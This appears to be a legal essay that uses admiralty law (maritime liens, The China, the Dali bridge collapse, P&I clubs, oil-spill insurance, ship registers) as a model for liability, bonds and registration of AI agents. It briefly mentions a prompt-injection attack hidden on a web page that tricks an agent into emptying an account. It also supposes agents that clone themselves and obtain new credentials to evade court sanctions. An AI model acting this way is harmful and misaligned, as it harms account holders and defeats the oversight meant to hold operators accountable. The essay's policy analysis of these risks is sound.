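American courts pay the costs of keeping and selling the ship first. Crew wages, rescue fees and compensation for collisions and injuries generally rank ahead of a mortgage, while suppliers who gave credit after the mortgage was on record usually rank behind it. English law ranks some claims differently and gives ordinary suppliers no maritime lien. Between liens of the same kind, the later one is often paid before the earlier one, which is the reverse of the usual rule on land. This makes sense for rescue, because a tug that brings a sinking ship into port saves the property from which the earlier claimants hope to collect.

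### The ship as a firm

Anderson argues that these rules amounted to an early form of company law. Investors owned shares in a ship and could sell them without asking the other owners. The owners of most of the shares chose the captain and the voyages. In a foreign port the captain could give repairers a lien on the ship, and an American case of 1824 suggests that even an owner could not create such a lien merely by ordering the work. The ship's creditors came ahead of the owners' personal creditors, and owners could cap what they owed for the captain's wrongs.

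A ship could even have a kind of property, since courts have treated a fishing permit as part of the vessel for the benefit of its creditors. But it never became a full legal person. It could not sue in its own name, and in 1869 the Supreme Court refused to let a steamboat bring an appeal.

Anderson found no evidence that the business company descended from the ship, and thinks the two developed similar features separately because traders had similar needs. They differ most in how victims are paid. Suppose a ship sells for $900,000 after costs. A fisherman is owed $800,000 for a collision, and a fuel company is owed $400,000. The fisherman collects the full $800,000 first, and the fuel company gets the remaining $100,000. If the defendant were an insolvent company with the same assets and debts, and neither creditor held security, each would get 75 cents on the dollar, or $600,000 for the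 fisherman and $300,000 for the fuel company. A bank with a mortgage over the company's assets would collect before either.

Anderson thinks the maritime ranking solves one of the hardest problems in company law. Unlike the fisherman, the fuel company chose its customer and could have charged more or asked for cash.

Legislators could copy this ranking for AI agents without making anything a legal person. For example, if an agent that trades for a small firm owes money to a cloud company, a data supplier and a stranger whose account it emptied by mistake, and the firm cannot pay all three, a statute could put the stranger first. Cloud companies would probably respond by asking for payment in advance or by checking more carefully whose agents they host. That would make credit more expensive for careful users too, but cloud companies can make these checks much more easily than strangers can.

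### A pilot the owner did not choose

A harbour pilot is a local expert who guides ships in and out of port. In the 1860s New York required foreign ships to take a licensed pilot, and the first one to offer his services had a right to the job. On 15 July 1863 the British steamship *China* was leaving for Liverpool with such a pilot in charge when it hit and sank an American brig, the *Kentucky*. The pilot had been grossly negligent, and the crew had followed his orders. The *China*'s owners argued that they should not have to pay for the mistake of a pilot the state had forced on them.

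In *The China* (1868), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that New York had compelled the captain to take the pilot, but held the ship liable anyway. Justice Noah Swayne wrote that the collision itself had created a lien on the ship. In his view, a ship's liability did not come from the law of employers and employees, so it did not matter whose employee the pilot was.

Swayne also gave practical reasons. A claim against the pilot alone would often be "a mere delusion", because a pilot could rarely pay for a sunken ship, and the worse the damage, the less likely the victim was to be compensated. The pilot worked for the ship's benefit and at its owners' expense, and the captain could remove him if he was drunk or obviously incompetent. The owners had also chosen to trade with New York. Either they or the owners of the *Kentucky* had to bear the loss, and Swayne thought the owners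 of the ship that caused the collision should bear it.

In December 1892 another New York pilot steered a French liner, *La Bretagne*, into a pier, causing more than $13,000 in damage. Again only the pilot was at fault, and the law still compelled foreign ships to take one. But admiralty courts could not then hear claims for damage on land, which included piers. The pier's owner had to sue the shipping company itself under the common law, and lost. Justice Horace Gray explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901) that an employer answers for employees because it chooses them and gives them orders. The shipping company had not chosen the pilot, so he was not its employee.

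The two decisions are consistent, but their combined effect was odd. The owner of a ship that a pilot hit could have the vessel he was piloting sold, while the owner of a pier he hit could sue only the pilot. Congress removed this difference in 1948 by letting admiralty courts hear claims for damage that ships do on land. Unlike Swayne, English judges excused both the ship and its owner when the law required the ship to take a pilot, until Parliament made owners liable in the Pilotage Act 1913.

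A business that builds an AI agent on another firm's model is in a similar position to the *China*'s owners. It cannot see how the model reaches its decisions and usually cannot retrain it. Sometimes it cannot even choose the model. For example, a health authority might require every clinic to use the same agent to sort patients by urgency. If the agent sends home a patient who needed surgery, the reasoning in *Homer Ramsdell* would favour the clinic, because it did not choose the agent. Under the reasoning in *The China*, the patient could claim against whatever assets the law had attached to the agent, and the clinic would be left to recover its loss from the developer.

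*The China* offers the better rule for victims, but some of Swayne's reasons apply differently to AI. Most deployers choose their model, so they have less of an excuse than the *China*'s owners. They can normally switch the agent off, much as the captain could remove a drunken pilot. But Swayne charged the ship partly because the pilot was poor, and an AI's deployer may also be poor compared with its developer. A clinic with three doctors may use a model from one of the richest companies in the world. In that case, Swayne's concern about payment is a reason to let an injured patient sue the developer directly. A direct suit would also spare the clinic from recovering its loss under a contract that may limit what the developer owes.

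### Is the ship really a person?

Judges have long disagreed about whether the ship itself is the wrongdoer or the action in rem is only a way to reach its owner. Justices Story, Swayne and Henry Brown treated the ship as a wrongdoer. In a 1902 passage that Anderson quotes, Brown wrote that a ship "is born when she is launched".

The U.S. Supreme Court's *The Western Maid* (1922) concerned collisions involving ships in the American government's service. Nobody could sue the government without its consent, so the claimants argued that the ships themselves had done wrong and that the claims lay dormant until the ships left public service. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the argument, and the government kept its immunity. He called the ship's personality "a fiction not a fact" and thought it would be strange if the law had created a fiction to make such claims possible. But he accepted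 that the fiction was in force for private wrongs, so *The China* remained good law.

The House of Lords went further in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in October 1997. According to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997), the *Indian Grace* was carrying munitions from Sweden to India when the crew found a fire in a hold. The cargo's owners sued the shipping company in India over cargo that never arrived, then began an action in rem in England over damage to the whole cargo. An English statute bars a second action on the same claim between the same parties once a court has given judgment. If the ship was a separate person, the parties were different and the English case could go ahead. The Lords held that the action in rem was really against the ship's owners, and stopped it. Lord Steyn compared legal fictions to scaffolding, which builders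 can take down once the building is finished.

His account does not fit the maritime lien well. If a court arrests a ship over a collision that happened before the present owner bought it, that owner may lose the ship despite having done nothing wrong and owing the victim nothing. That is hard to describe as a claim against the owner. He set liens aside, and the claim in *The Indian Grace* did not depend on one.

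The choice of theory sometimes decides a case, as it did for the munitions. But Story and Holmes would both have allowed the victim of a collision to force the sale of a private ship. Legislators can likewise attach a claim to a thing without first deciding what kind of thing it is.

### Arresting an AI agent

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, apply the example of ships to AI agents that have no owner. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. It then causes harm, and the victim can find nobody to sue. They suggest giving such an agent a form of legal personhood, so that a court could give judgment against it and then seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software. (Like Kurki, they regard personhood as a bundle that a society can take apart.)

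They also consider a simpler solution, requiring a responsible human or company for every agent. They think this would fail when the owner dies or hides behind anonymous companies. They add that an owner who can be found may avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

Hidden owners are a difficulty. Dead owners are less of a problem, because most leave an estate and somebody to administer it. The argument about foresight supports making owners strictly liable, as the keepers of dangerous animals are, rather than suing the software.

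Alexander and colleagues deny that actions in rem recognise any agency or personhood in objects. They see such an action only as a way to get relief when the person responsible is absent or unknown. They cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the court decided who should have the casks and did not hold the wine responsible.

They are right about the wine, but ships are a harder case. The *China*'s owners were known, and they came to court to defend their ship. They lost, although by the reasoning in *Homer Ramsdell* the same claim would have failed against them personally. The action in rem therefore changed who bore the loss, which goes beyond finding a missing defendant.

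Their objection still weakens the case for making AI agents legal persons. A court that can dispose of wine without making it a person can also freeze an agent's bank account without making the agent a person. Leibo and colleagues could accept much of this, since they make no claim about what an AI agent really is. Their proposal then depends on whether seizure would work.

Seizure also leaves open what counts as a wrong. In the collision cases, a captain, sailor or pilot had steered badly, and judges knew what competent steering looked like. If an AI agent sells a client's shares at a terrible price without human involvement, the court would need either a standard for the agent's own conduct, such as what a competent broker would have done, or a rule of strict liability.

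### What is there to seize?

A ship is well suited to arrest because it is in one place at a time, has to enter ports to earn money, takes a long time to replace, and can be sold. Arrest can still fail, although Leibo and colleagues describe the ship as a defendant that a court can always sanction. A ship that sinks in the collision that led to the claim is worth almost nothing, and one that stays away from cooperative ports is out of reach.

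An AI agent typically consists of a model, instructions, a memory of earlier work, and the tools and passwords it uses. The model usually either belongs to a developer with many other customers or is free for anyone to download. A seized copy would therefore be worth as little to the victim as one handed over under noxal surrender, and another copy might carry on working. The operator would be under little pressure to come to court, since starting a replacement may take only minutes. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent under sanction could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as people abandon an indebted company and carry on the same business through a new one.

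American courts tie a maritime lien to the particular ship, which suggests one way to deal with copies of an AI agent. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused a lien to a company that had supplied coal to the owner of a fishing fleet, who used it both in the ships and in factories on shore. The Michigan Law Review's *Note and Comment* reads the decision as drawing a sharper line between the ship's personality and its owner's. If courts tied claims to the particular copy of an agent, an operator could defeat a claim by deleting the copy that did the harm.

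English law lets some claimants arrest another ship that belongs to the same owner. The English action over the *Indian Grace*'s cargo was against a sister ship, the *Indian Endurance*. By analogy, a victim could claim against every agent the same operator runs. That would stop operators from escaping liability by deleting the agent that caused the harm, but it requires a known operator, which an ownerless agent lacks. Letting the victim claim against every copy of the same model would be worse, because it would burden thousands of businesses that had nothing to do with the harm.

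Arresting software could still help preserve evidence. A court could order the company that hosts an agent to suspend it and keep an exact copy of its instructions, memory and logs. Those records might show who set the agent running, and the victim could then sue that person in the ordinary way. For the arrest itself to provide compensation, the court would have to look for things that the agent needs and cannot copy.

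The most obvious thing for a court to seize from an AI agent is its money. A bank can freeze an account on a court's order, and nobody has to hold an auction. But an agent can empty an account in seconds, while a ship needs days to get away. A maritime lien also follows the ship to an innocent buyer, whereas someone who honestly receives money in exchange for goods can generally keep it. The court would therefore have to freeze the account very early, perhaps as soon as the victim files a claim. Competitors could abuse such a rule to shut down an honest business for a week. Maritime law has the same problem and offers only a weak remedy, because a shipowner can usually recover damages for a wrongful arrest only by proving bad faith or gross negligence.

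Every agent also needs computing power. Cutting it off is a good way to stop a known agent if the court can find the host and has authority over it. The hardware is a less promising source of compensation, because it usually belongs to a cloud company that rents it to many customers. Maritime law might not protect that company. Anderson quotes *The Barnstable* (1901), in which the Supreme Court said that a ship could be liable for the negligence of anyone lawfully in possession of it, including someone who had hired it. If courts treated a server like a ship, a cloud company could lose the server because of what a customer's agent did.

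Somebody would therefore have to decide which parts of the system count as the ship and which as the cargo. It would be fairer to treat the server as an outsider's property and seize only the computing time that the agent's operator has paid for in advance. A court might be able to cancel that time and collect a refund, though an agent that pays by the hour will have very little prepaid time.

The third possibility is to seize the agent's cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that let their holders move digital money or prove their identity to a website. The agent may have another copy of a key, so a court seizing digital money would have to use the key immediately to move the funds to an address that only the court controls. With a login, it would be simpler to order the website to cancel the key, which would keep the agent out but would not raise any money. Leibo and colleagues also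 suggest that a court could seize an agent's registered title, meaning its official permission to do business, but this would first require a register of agents.

Even if a court could seize all of these things, they might not be worth much. A ship heavy enough to sink another is usually valuable, so the victim of a collision has a fair chance of recovering a large part of the loss. By contrast, an AI agent with only fifty dollars in its account can delete all of a company's customer records.

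## Bonds, insurance and capped liability

Ships can also do far more damage than they are worth. Shipowners long ago persuaded legislators to cap what they owe after an accident, while creditors and governments required someone with money to promise in advance to pay. Both arrangements applied after a container ship destroyed a bridge in Baltimore.

### The *Dali*

Early on 26 March 2024 the *Dali*, a Singapore-registered ship almost 300 metres long, left Baltimore for Sri Lanka with 4,679 containers and a harbour pilot on board. It lost power in the shipping channel, regained it briefly and lost it again. At about 1:28 a.m. it drifted into a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, and the bridge collapsed. Six of the eight construction workers on the bridge died. Federal investigators later traced the blackout to a loose wire.

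Six days after the collapse, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, filed a *Petition for Exoneration from or Limitation of Liability* (2024) in federal court. They asked the judge to find that they owed nothing or, failing that, to limit their combined liability to all the victims to $43.67 million.

They relied on the Limitation of Liability Act, which Congress passed in 1851 to encourage investment in shipping. Under the U.S. Code's *General limit of liability*, an owner's liability may not exceed "the value of the vessel and pending freight", which is what the ship earns for the voyage. Courts value the ship after the accident, so the owner subtracts the damage:

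| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the *Dali* before the accident | $90,000,000 |
| Minus estimated repairs | $28,000,000 |
| Minus estimated salvage costs | $19,500,000 |
| Plus pending freight (36 days' hire at $32,500 a day) | $1,170,000 |
| **Proposed limit** | **$43,670,000** |

An odd result of capping liability at the ship's value after an accident is that the worse the damage to the ship, the less its owner owes. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* broke up off Cornwall in 1967, its owners asked an American court to limit their liability to $50, the value of the one lifeboat that survived.

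Congress has softened the rule for injuries and deaths by requiring most owners of seagoing ships to make at least $420 per ton available for those claims. For the *Dali*, that would be about $40 million. Many other countries use a convention that bases the whole limit on tonnage, so damage to the ship does not reduce it. At the convention's current rates, the limit for a ship of the *Dali*'s size would be roughly $175 million for deaths and property damage together.

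### What the owner knew

The American cap covers only losses that happen "without the privity or knowledge of the owner". The judge first asks whether negligence or an unfit ship caused the accident. If so, the owner must prove that it did not know of the fault and had no part in it. Squire Patton Boggs' *Without Limits?* explains that the law treats a company as knowing what its managers and supervisors know, including those on shore. It cites an earlier bridge disaster, in which a freighter brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida in 1980, killing 35 people. The courts refused to cap the owner's liability.

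A company therefore usually keeps the cap after a captain's sudden mistake at sea, but loses it if head office knew about a dangerous shortcut. This became important for the *Dali* on 12 May 2026, when prosecutors announced criminal charges against two Synergy companies and the ship's technical superintendent. According to AP (2026), prosecutors accuse the operator of deliberately relying on an improper fuel pump and lying about it to investigators. Synergy denies the charges. Because a superintendent's knowledge counts as the company's, Synergy could lose the cap if the charges are proved.

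Synergy also had to show that it could use the cap. Only an owner, or a firm with an owner's degree of control, may do so, so Synergy told the court that it had "substantial control" of the ship. The judge left that question for trial. An AI agent's deployer and developer may each insist that the other was in charge. A similar rule for agents would have the useful side effect of requiring a firm that wanted the cap to admit that it controlled the agent.

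### What the victims received

The owner and manager settled the largest claims for far more than the proposed limit. They paid the federal government $101.98 million, almost all of the $103.08 million it claimed for responding to the collapse, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit*. Maryland, which owned the bridge, settled for $2.25 billion, more than fifty times the limit. The families of the dead workers settled for undisclosed sums.

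The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026) says the state examined the two companies' resources, "including available insurance limits", before it agreed to settle. So the amount of insurance probably mattered more to Maryland than the value of the damaged ship. The companies also had reason to doubt that the cap would hold. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, had tried to limit its liability for the 2010 disaster to about $27 million. It lost in court and agreed to pay $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties, according to The Maritime Executive's *Victims’ Families Settle on the Eve of the Dali Civil Trial*.

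The trial on the cap was due to begin on 1 June 2026, but Judge James Bredar postponed it indefinitely after the last-minute settlements. Most of the remaining claimants had lost money but no property. Claims Journal's *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of All Economic Loss Claims* (2026) mentions a propane supplier whose route across the river had become 30 miles longer, and dockworkers who had no cargo to unload.

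On 25 August Bredar dismissed most of these claims. He followed the rule in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927) that someone who suffers only financial loss generally cannot recover it from a person who negligently damaged somebody else's property. In that case, a dry dock had negligently damaged a ship's propeller, and the Supreme Court refused compensation to the firm that had hired the ship and lost two weeks' use of it. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reports that a few claims survived, including Baltimore's for a damaged water main and four for cargo. Nobody has reported a ruling on whether the 1851 Act's cap protects either company.

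The rule in *Robins* could matter a great deal for AI agents, because much of the harm they do is financial. Suppose a retailer's agent wipes a supplier's database and two hundred shops cannot restock for a week. The supplier might persuade a court that its data were property, but the shops would be in the dockworkers' position. A bond would not help them, since it pays only what the operator legally owes.

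Grace Ocean and Synergy also sued the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, in Pennsylvania in July 2025 to recover money, alleging that defects in the ship had contributed to the blackout. A judge dismissed the case a year later without deciding whether the ship was defective. The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere* explains that the evidence and witnesses were in Asia, and that a 2016 contract sent disputes to arbitration in London. The companies have appealed, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*. A deployer that pays for an AI agent's mistake and then tries to recover the money from the developer could face a similar arbitration clause in its licence.

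### A promise in place of the ship

Under the U.S. Code's *Rule E*, the owner of an arrested ship and the claimant may agree on security for the ship's release. If they cannot agree, the judge sets a bond large enough to cover the claim with interest and costs, but no more than twice the claim or the value of the ship, whichever is smaller. For a ship worth $30 million, the bond could be at most $10 million on a $5 million claim and $30 million on a $50 million claim.

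The owner's insurer often provides the security by writing a letter of undertaking, a promise to pay the eventual judgment up to a stated sum. Chambers' *Shipping 2025* (2025) notes that such a letter can free the ship if both sides accept it. The claimant then relies on the insurer's promise, which still holds if the ship later sinks. In the *Dali* case, the insurer Britannia gave a similar promise, for $43,671,000 plus 6% annual interest, to back the companies' proposed limit on their liability.

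Security of this kind would make it less risky for a court to freeze an AI agent's bank account as soon as a victim files a claim. If an insurer could lift the freeze within an hour by promising to pay, an honest business would keep trading and the victim would still have a fund to claim against.

A judge may still want to keep the thing itself for a time. In November 2026 the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* hit a river cruise ship docked in New Orleans. About 240 people were on board the cruise ship, and all of them survived. The tanker's lawyers argued that the court should release it because it was in good order and its steering had failed without warning. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities* reports that one judge refused and another ordered the tanker's operator and insurers to preserve evidence. An operator that has posted security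 for an AI agent should likewise have to keep the agent's logs.

### How shipowners insure one another

Shipowners usually insure their vessels with commercial insurers, but most cover claims by other people through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. The members own the clubs, so they insure one another. According to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025), the clubs in the main international group cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

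Skuld's *Renewal Update II* (2025) sets out how the clubs divide a large claim. The shipowner's own club pays the first $10 million, and all the clubs in the group share the next $90 million. Above $100 million they rely on reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. When the *Dali* hit the bridge, this reinsurance provided $2 billion of cover, with another $1 billion for a larger disaster.

The two published *Dali* settlements come to about $2.35 billion. If this cover applied to the full amount, no single club would need enough money to replace the bridge. The owner's club would pay $10 million, the clubs together $90 million, the main reinsurance $2 billion and the extra layer the remaining $252 million.

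Members pay for such losses through later premiums. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26* reports that the cost of reinsurance rose for every type of ship after the Baltimore collapse and an active hurricane season. Rates for most types fell the following year. Araullo's *Container shipowners face major P&I reinsurance rate hike for 2026-27* reports that the rate for container ships instead rose 15%, to $1.0237 per gross ton. At that rate, the owner of a ship the *Dali*'s size would pay about $97,000 a year towards the group's reinsurance, on top of the ordinary premium.

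Clubs have traditionally protected their members better than the people their members injure. Many clubs have a rule that they reimburse a shipowner only after the owner has paid the victim. In 1990 the House of Lords enforced such a rule against cargo owners with claims on insolvent shipowners. Because the shipowners could not pay, the clubs owed nothing. Parliament has since changed this for deaths and injuries, but a victim of an AI agent would be unable to recover from an insolvent operator's insurer if the policy contained such a clause and the law allowed it.

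### No cover, no entry

Oil pollution law closed that gap for tankers. After the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, governments agreed on the Civil Liability Convention of 1969, which they replaced with a stronger version in 1992. A tanker's owner is strictly liable for pollution damage, up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage. The owner loses that limit only by causing the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen.

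In exchange for limited liability, the owner of any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance or other security for the full amount of the limit, and the ship carries a certificate to prove it. Countries that have joined the treaty must demand this cover from every such tanker that uses their ports, even one registered in a country that has not joined. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which cannot use the owner's bankruptcy as a defence. If the damage exceeds the owner's limit, additional compensation comes from an international fund, financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea.

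The United States never joined the international conventions on liability for oil spills. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act requires most ships over 300 gross tons to prove that they can pay up to the statutory limit, and the Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship that has no certificate. The limit does not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules. The main P&I clubs objected to claimants being able to sue them directly and refused to provide the guarantees, so some people predicted that tankers would stop calling at American ports. Specialist guarantors provided the guarantees instead, and tankers continued to call.

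The system works because an oil tanker has to use a port, and an official there can ask for the certificate. Banks, cloud companies and payment networks could make the same check on AI agents. For example, a bank could require proof of $1 million of cover before it let an agent move a customer's money. It would need a quick way to confirm with the insurer that the certificate was genuine and covered that agent.

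Under the oil convention, a tanker's owner is not liable if somebody else caused all the damage on purpose. Legislators would have to change this rule for AI agents. Otherwise, if a criminal hid instructions on a web page and tricked an agent into emptying an account, the victim would have no claim against the operator or its insurer. Such tricks are a foreseeable risk of letting an agent read text written by strangers, so compulsory cover should include them.

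### The judgment-proof problem

Compulsory cover is also meant to make operators more careful. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, is $1 million a year. A precaution that halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by $500,000 a year, so it is worth taking if it costs $400,000 a year.

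But suppose the operator has only $10 million to lose. The precaution then lowers its own expected loss from $100,000 to $50,000, so a sensible operator would not spend $400,000 on it. The table repeats the calculation for larger stakes.

| Amount the operator can lose | Yearly saving to the operator | Does a $400,000 precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50,000 | No |
| $43.67 million | $218,350 | No |
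| $80 million | $400,000 | It breaks even |
| $100 million | $500,000 | Yes |

The second row uses the *Dali*'s proposed limit. If a firm worth billions could be liable for at most $43.67 million, it would have no more reason to take the precaution than a firm that owned only that much. This is the main argument against capping liability. The 1851 Act reduces the problem by removing the cap when managers knew of the danger, but this exception gives them a reason not to look for dangers.

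Requiring every operator to deposit $80 million in cash would be wasteful. If the operator could otherwise earn 5% on the money, the deposit would cost it $4 million a year, four times the expected harm. Insurance is much cheaper. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, $100 million of cover would cost $1 million a year without the precaution and $500,000 with it, so the operator would spend $400,000 on the precaution to save $500,000 in premiums.

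This works only if the insurer can check that the operator has taken the precaution. An insurer that cannot tell careful operators from careless ones must charge them all the same premium, so the precaution saves the operator almost nothing. Insurers can send surveyors aboard a ship, but for AI agents they would need access to permissions, logs and test results, and a right to learn of changes during the policy year.

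### A bond for an AI agent

#### How large should it be?

The size of the bond depends partly on its purpose. To compensate victims fully, the bond must be as large as the harm. To make a precaution worthwhile, the bond must equal the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in the yearly chance of harm. In the example, that is $400,000 divided by 0.005, or $80 million. If a $20,000 precaution, such as having a person confirm every large deletion, reduced the chance just as much, a $4 million bond would be enough. Even a fairly small bond can therefore encourage cheap precautions.

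The law should base the figure on something like a ship's tonnage, which an official can measure beforehand and which bears some relation to the damage the ship can do. It should not follow the 1851 Act and use the agent's value after the accident, because a deleted agent is worth nothing. The closest equivalent to tonnage for an agent is probably its access. If an agent can spend $20,000 a day and its operator checks the account every evening, it will rarely waste much more than $20,000 before somebody notices, and a $50,000 bond would comfortably cover the loss.

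Access to other people's systems is harder to measure. An agent that can change hospital records could do little damage or an enormous amount, and no spending limit would contain that damage. Regulators could start with rough bands based on the number of people whose records or money the agent can reach, and revise them as claims come in. For losses above the highest band, they could copy the oil fund and collect contributions from the developers whose models the agents use.

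#### What loss data can insurers use?

P&I clubs have long experience of collisions, groundings and spills. Because they share every claim above $10 million, each club also learns about the others' worst losses, and the group can charge container ships and tankers different rates. A ship may stay in service for twenty-five years, so last year's claims are a reasonable guide to next year's.

Insurers have much less information about AI agents. A developer may replace a model several times during a one-year policy, and each new version can remove old faults or introduce new ones. Many firms would rather absorb a loss than admit that their agent caused it. Laboratory tests help by measuring how often an agent misbehaves, but an insurer also needs to know how much the misbehaviour costs. An operator whose agent wrongly deletes a file once in ten thousand tasks might lose nothing if it has backups,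 or be ruined if it has none.

An insurance pool modelled on shipowners' mutual insurance clubs could help by making its members report losses to one another. But the clubs can share risk cheaply because ships rarely sink at the same time, and agents built on the same model may all fail on the same day.

#### What event should trigger payment?

A surety usually pays once a court has found the operator liable or the operator has admitted liability. That process is workable for a $5 million loss, but few victims would go to court over $3,000. For small losses, an insurer could pay automatically if the logs showed that the agent had exceeded its written permissions and that money had left the victim's account. This would resemble the rule for oil spills, under which the victim has to prove the spill and the damage but not carelessness.

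An automatic trigger would miss serious mistakes that an agent makes within its permissions, such as selling a client's shares far too cheaply. A court or an arbitrator would still have to judge those mistakes. The operator usually keeps the logs, so an insurer should treat missing logs as a reason to pay.

### What insurers offer

Until 2025 few business insurance policies mentioned AI. An insurer might have had to pay for an agent's mistake under a general liability, professional or cyber policy that it had priced without considering agents. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some have begun to remove it.

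Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes that cover only for wrongs such as defamation, and CG 35 08 applies to policies on products and completed work.

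Insurers and policyholders could disagree about how these forms apply to agents. Most agents run on language models and issue commands as text or code, so an insurer could say that any resulting harm arose out of generated content. If an agent caused harm by opening a valve, for example, the policyholder could reply that the harm came from that action and the text was incidental. A firm that relies on agents should agree with its insurer on how the wording applies before it buys the policy.

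The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional services and the management of employee benefits. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI by any person or entity. A company could therefore lose cover for a claim based on a supplier's use of an agent, even if the company used none itself.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, including those from agents. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one developer's mistake.

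Other insurers have started to sell cover that names AI. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London backed a policy from the start-up Armilla for losses caused by faulty AI tools. It pays if a tool performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it, for example if the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct falls from 95% to 85%. That trigger is easy to measure, but it is better suited to gradual decline than to sudden failure, such as when an agent works perfectly for a year and then empties an account. By the end of August 2026 Insurance Journal was running the headline "As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Adapt Policies".

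Anthropic has warned that the industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe, so requiring unlimited insurance looks unrealistic. Such a requirement might keep small operators out of the market, while the largest developers insured themselves. The guarantors who replaced the P&I clubs in the United States promised to pay a sum that Congress had fixed in advance. Insurers would probably be more willing to cover AI agents on similar terms, but victims would then need another source of money for any loss above the limit.

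## Ship registers, flags and the identity of an AI agent

A port official who checks a tanker's insurance needs to know that the certificate belongs to the tanker at the dock. Ships can be renamed, repainted and sold, and the people who control them may live on the other side of the world. Countries therefore register merchant ships, which ties each ship to a name, an owner and a country, and makes that country responsible for inspecting it. Several schemes would do something similar for AI agents, but whoever sets up a register must first decide what counts as one agent.

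### What registration does

Besides its name, owner and Singapore registration, the *Dali* had a permanent number, 9697428. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, requires such a number for most large ships. A ship keeps its number for life, even if its name, owner and country all change. The last digit helps clerks catch typing errors. To check it, multiply the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and add the results. The sum should end in the same digit as the ship's number. For the *Dali*, the sum is 188, and both end in 8.

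A ship's flag state is the country where it is registered. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in the United Nations' *Part VII High Seas*, lets every country decide which ships may fly its flag. On the high seas, only the flag state normally has authority over the ship. In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register and to ensure that a qualified surveyor inspects each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and that a qualified master (captain) is in charge. The flag state must also hold an inquiry if the ship causes a serious accident on the high seas.

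Most flag states leave much of the inspecting to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register that set technical standards for ships and check that ships meet them. The shipowner pays the society and can move to another one, so a society has some reason to be lenient. Courts can give societies a reason to be stricter by holding them liable. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, which the Italian society RINA had certified, broke in two off Brittany and polluted the coast. In 2012 France's highest court upheld RINA's liability. Companies that test AI agents for the firms that sell them would have the same reason to be lenient, and a similar threat of liability might make them stricter.

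Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but doesn't define it. In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that had been selling fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no authority over the ship's owner or operator. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea disagreed. It held that the genuine link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and does not let other countries challenge a ship's registration (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025, *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*). A country that suspects neglect can report it to the flag state, but this achieves little if the flag state is unwilling to act.

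### A ship without a crew still has a master

In June 2022 the *Mayflower*, a research ship with nobody on board, crossed the Atlantic controlled by software that chose its course using cameras, radar and the collision rules. Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, describes the ship as fully autonomous. Such ships were still rare in May 2026, when the IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to large cargo ships on international voyages. According to Sea and Job's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships* (2026), the code will be voluntary for at least two years, after which the IMO intends to make it mandatory.

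IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, but it says the master should always be human and able to intervene. The master may work from a control centre on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

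A certificate under the code covers a particular way of operating. The owner must describe where and in what conditions the ship will sail, and which tasks the software will perform. If the ship leaves those limits, it should enter a "fallback state" that the designers have planned and tested, such as stopping and holding its position. The ship also keeps logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what the software decided.

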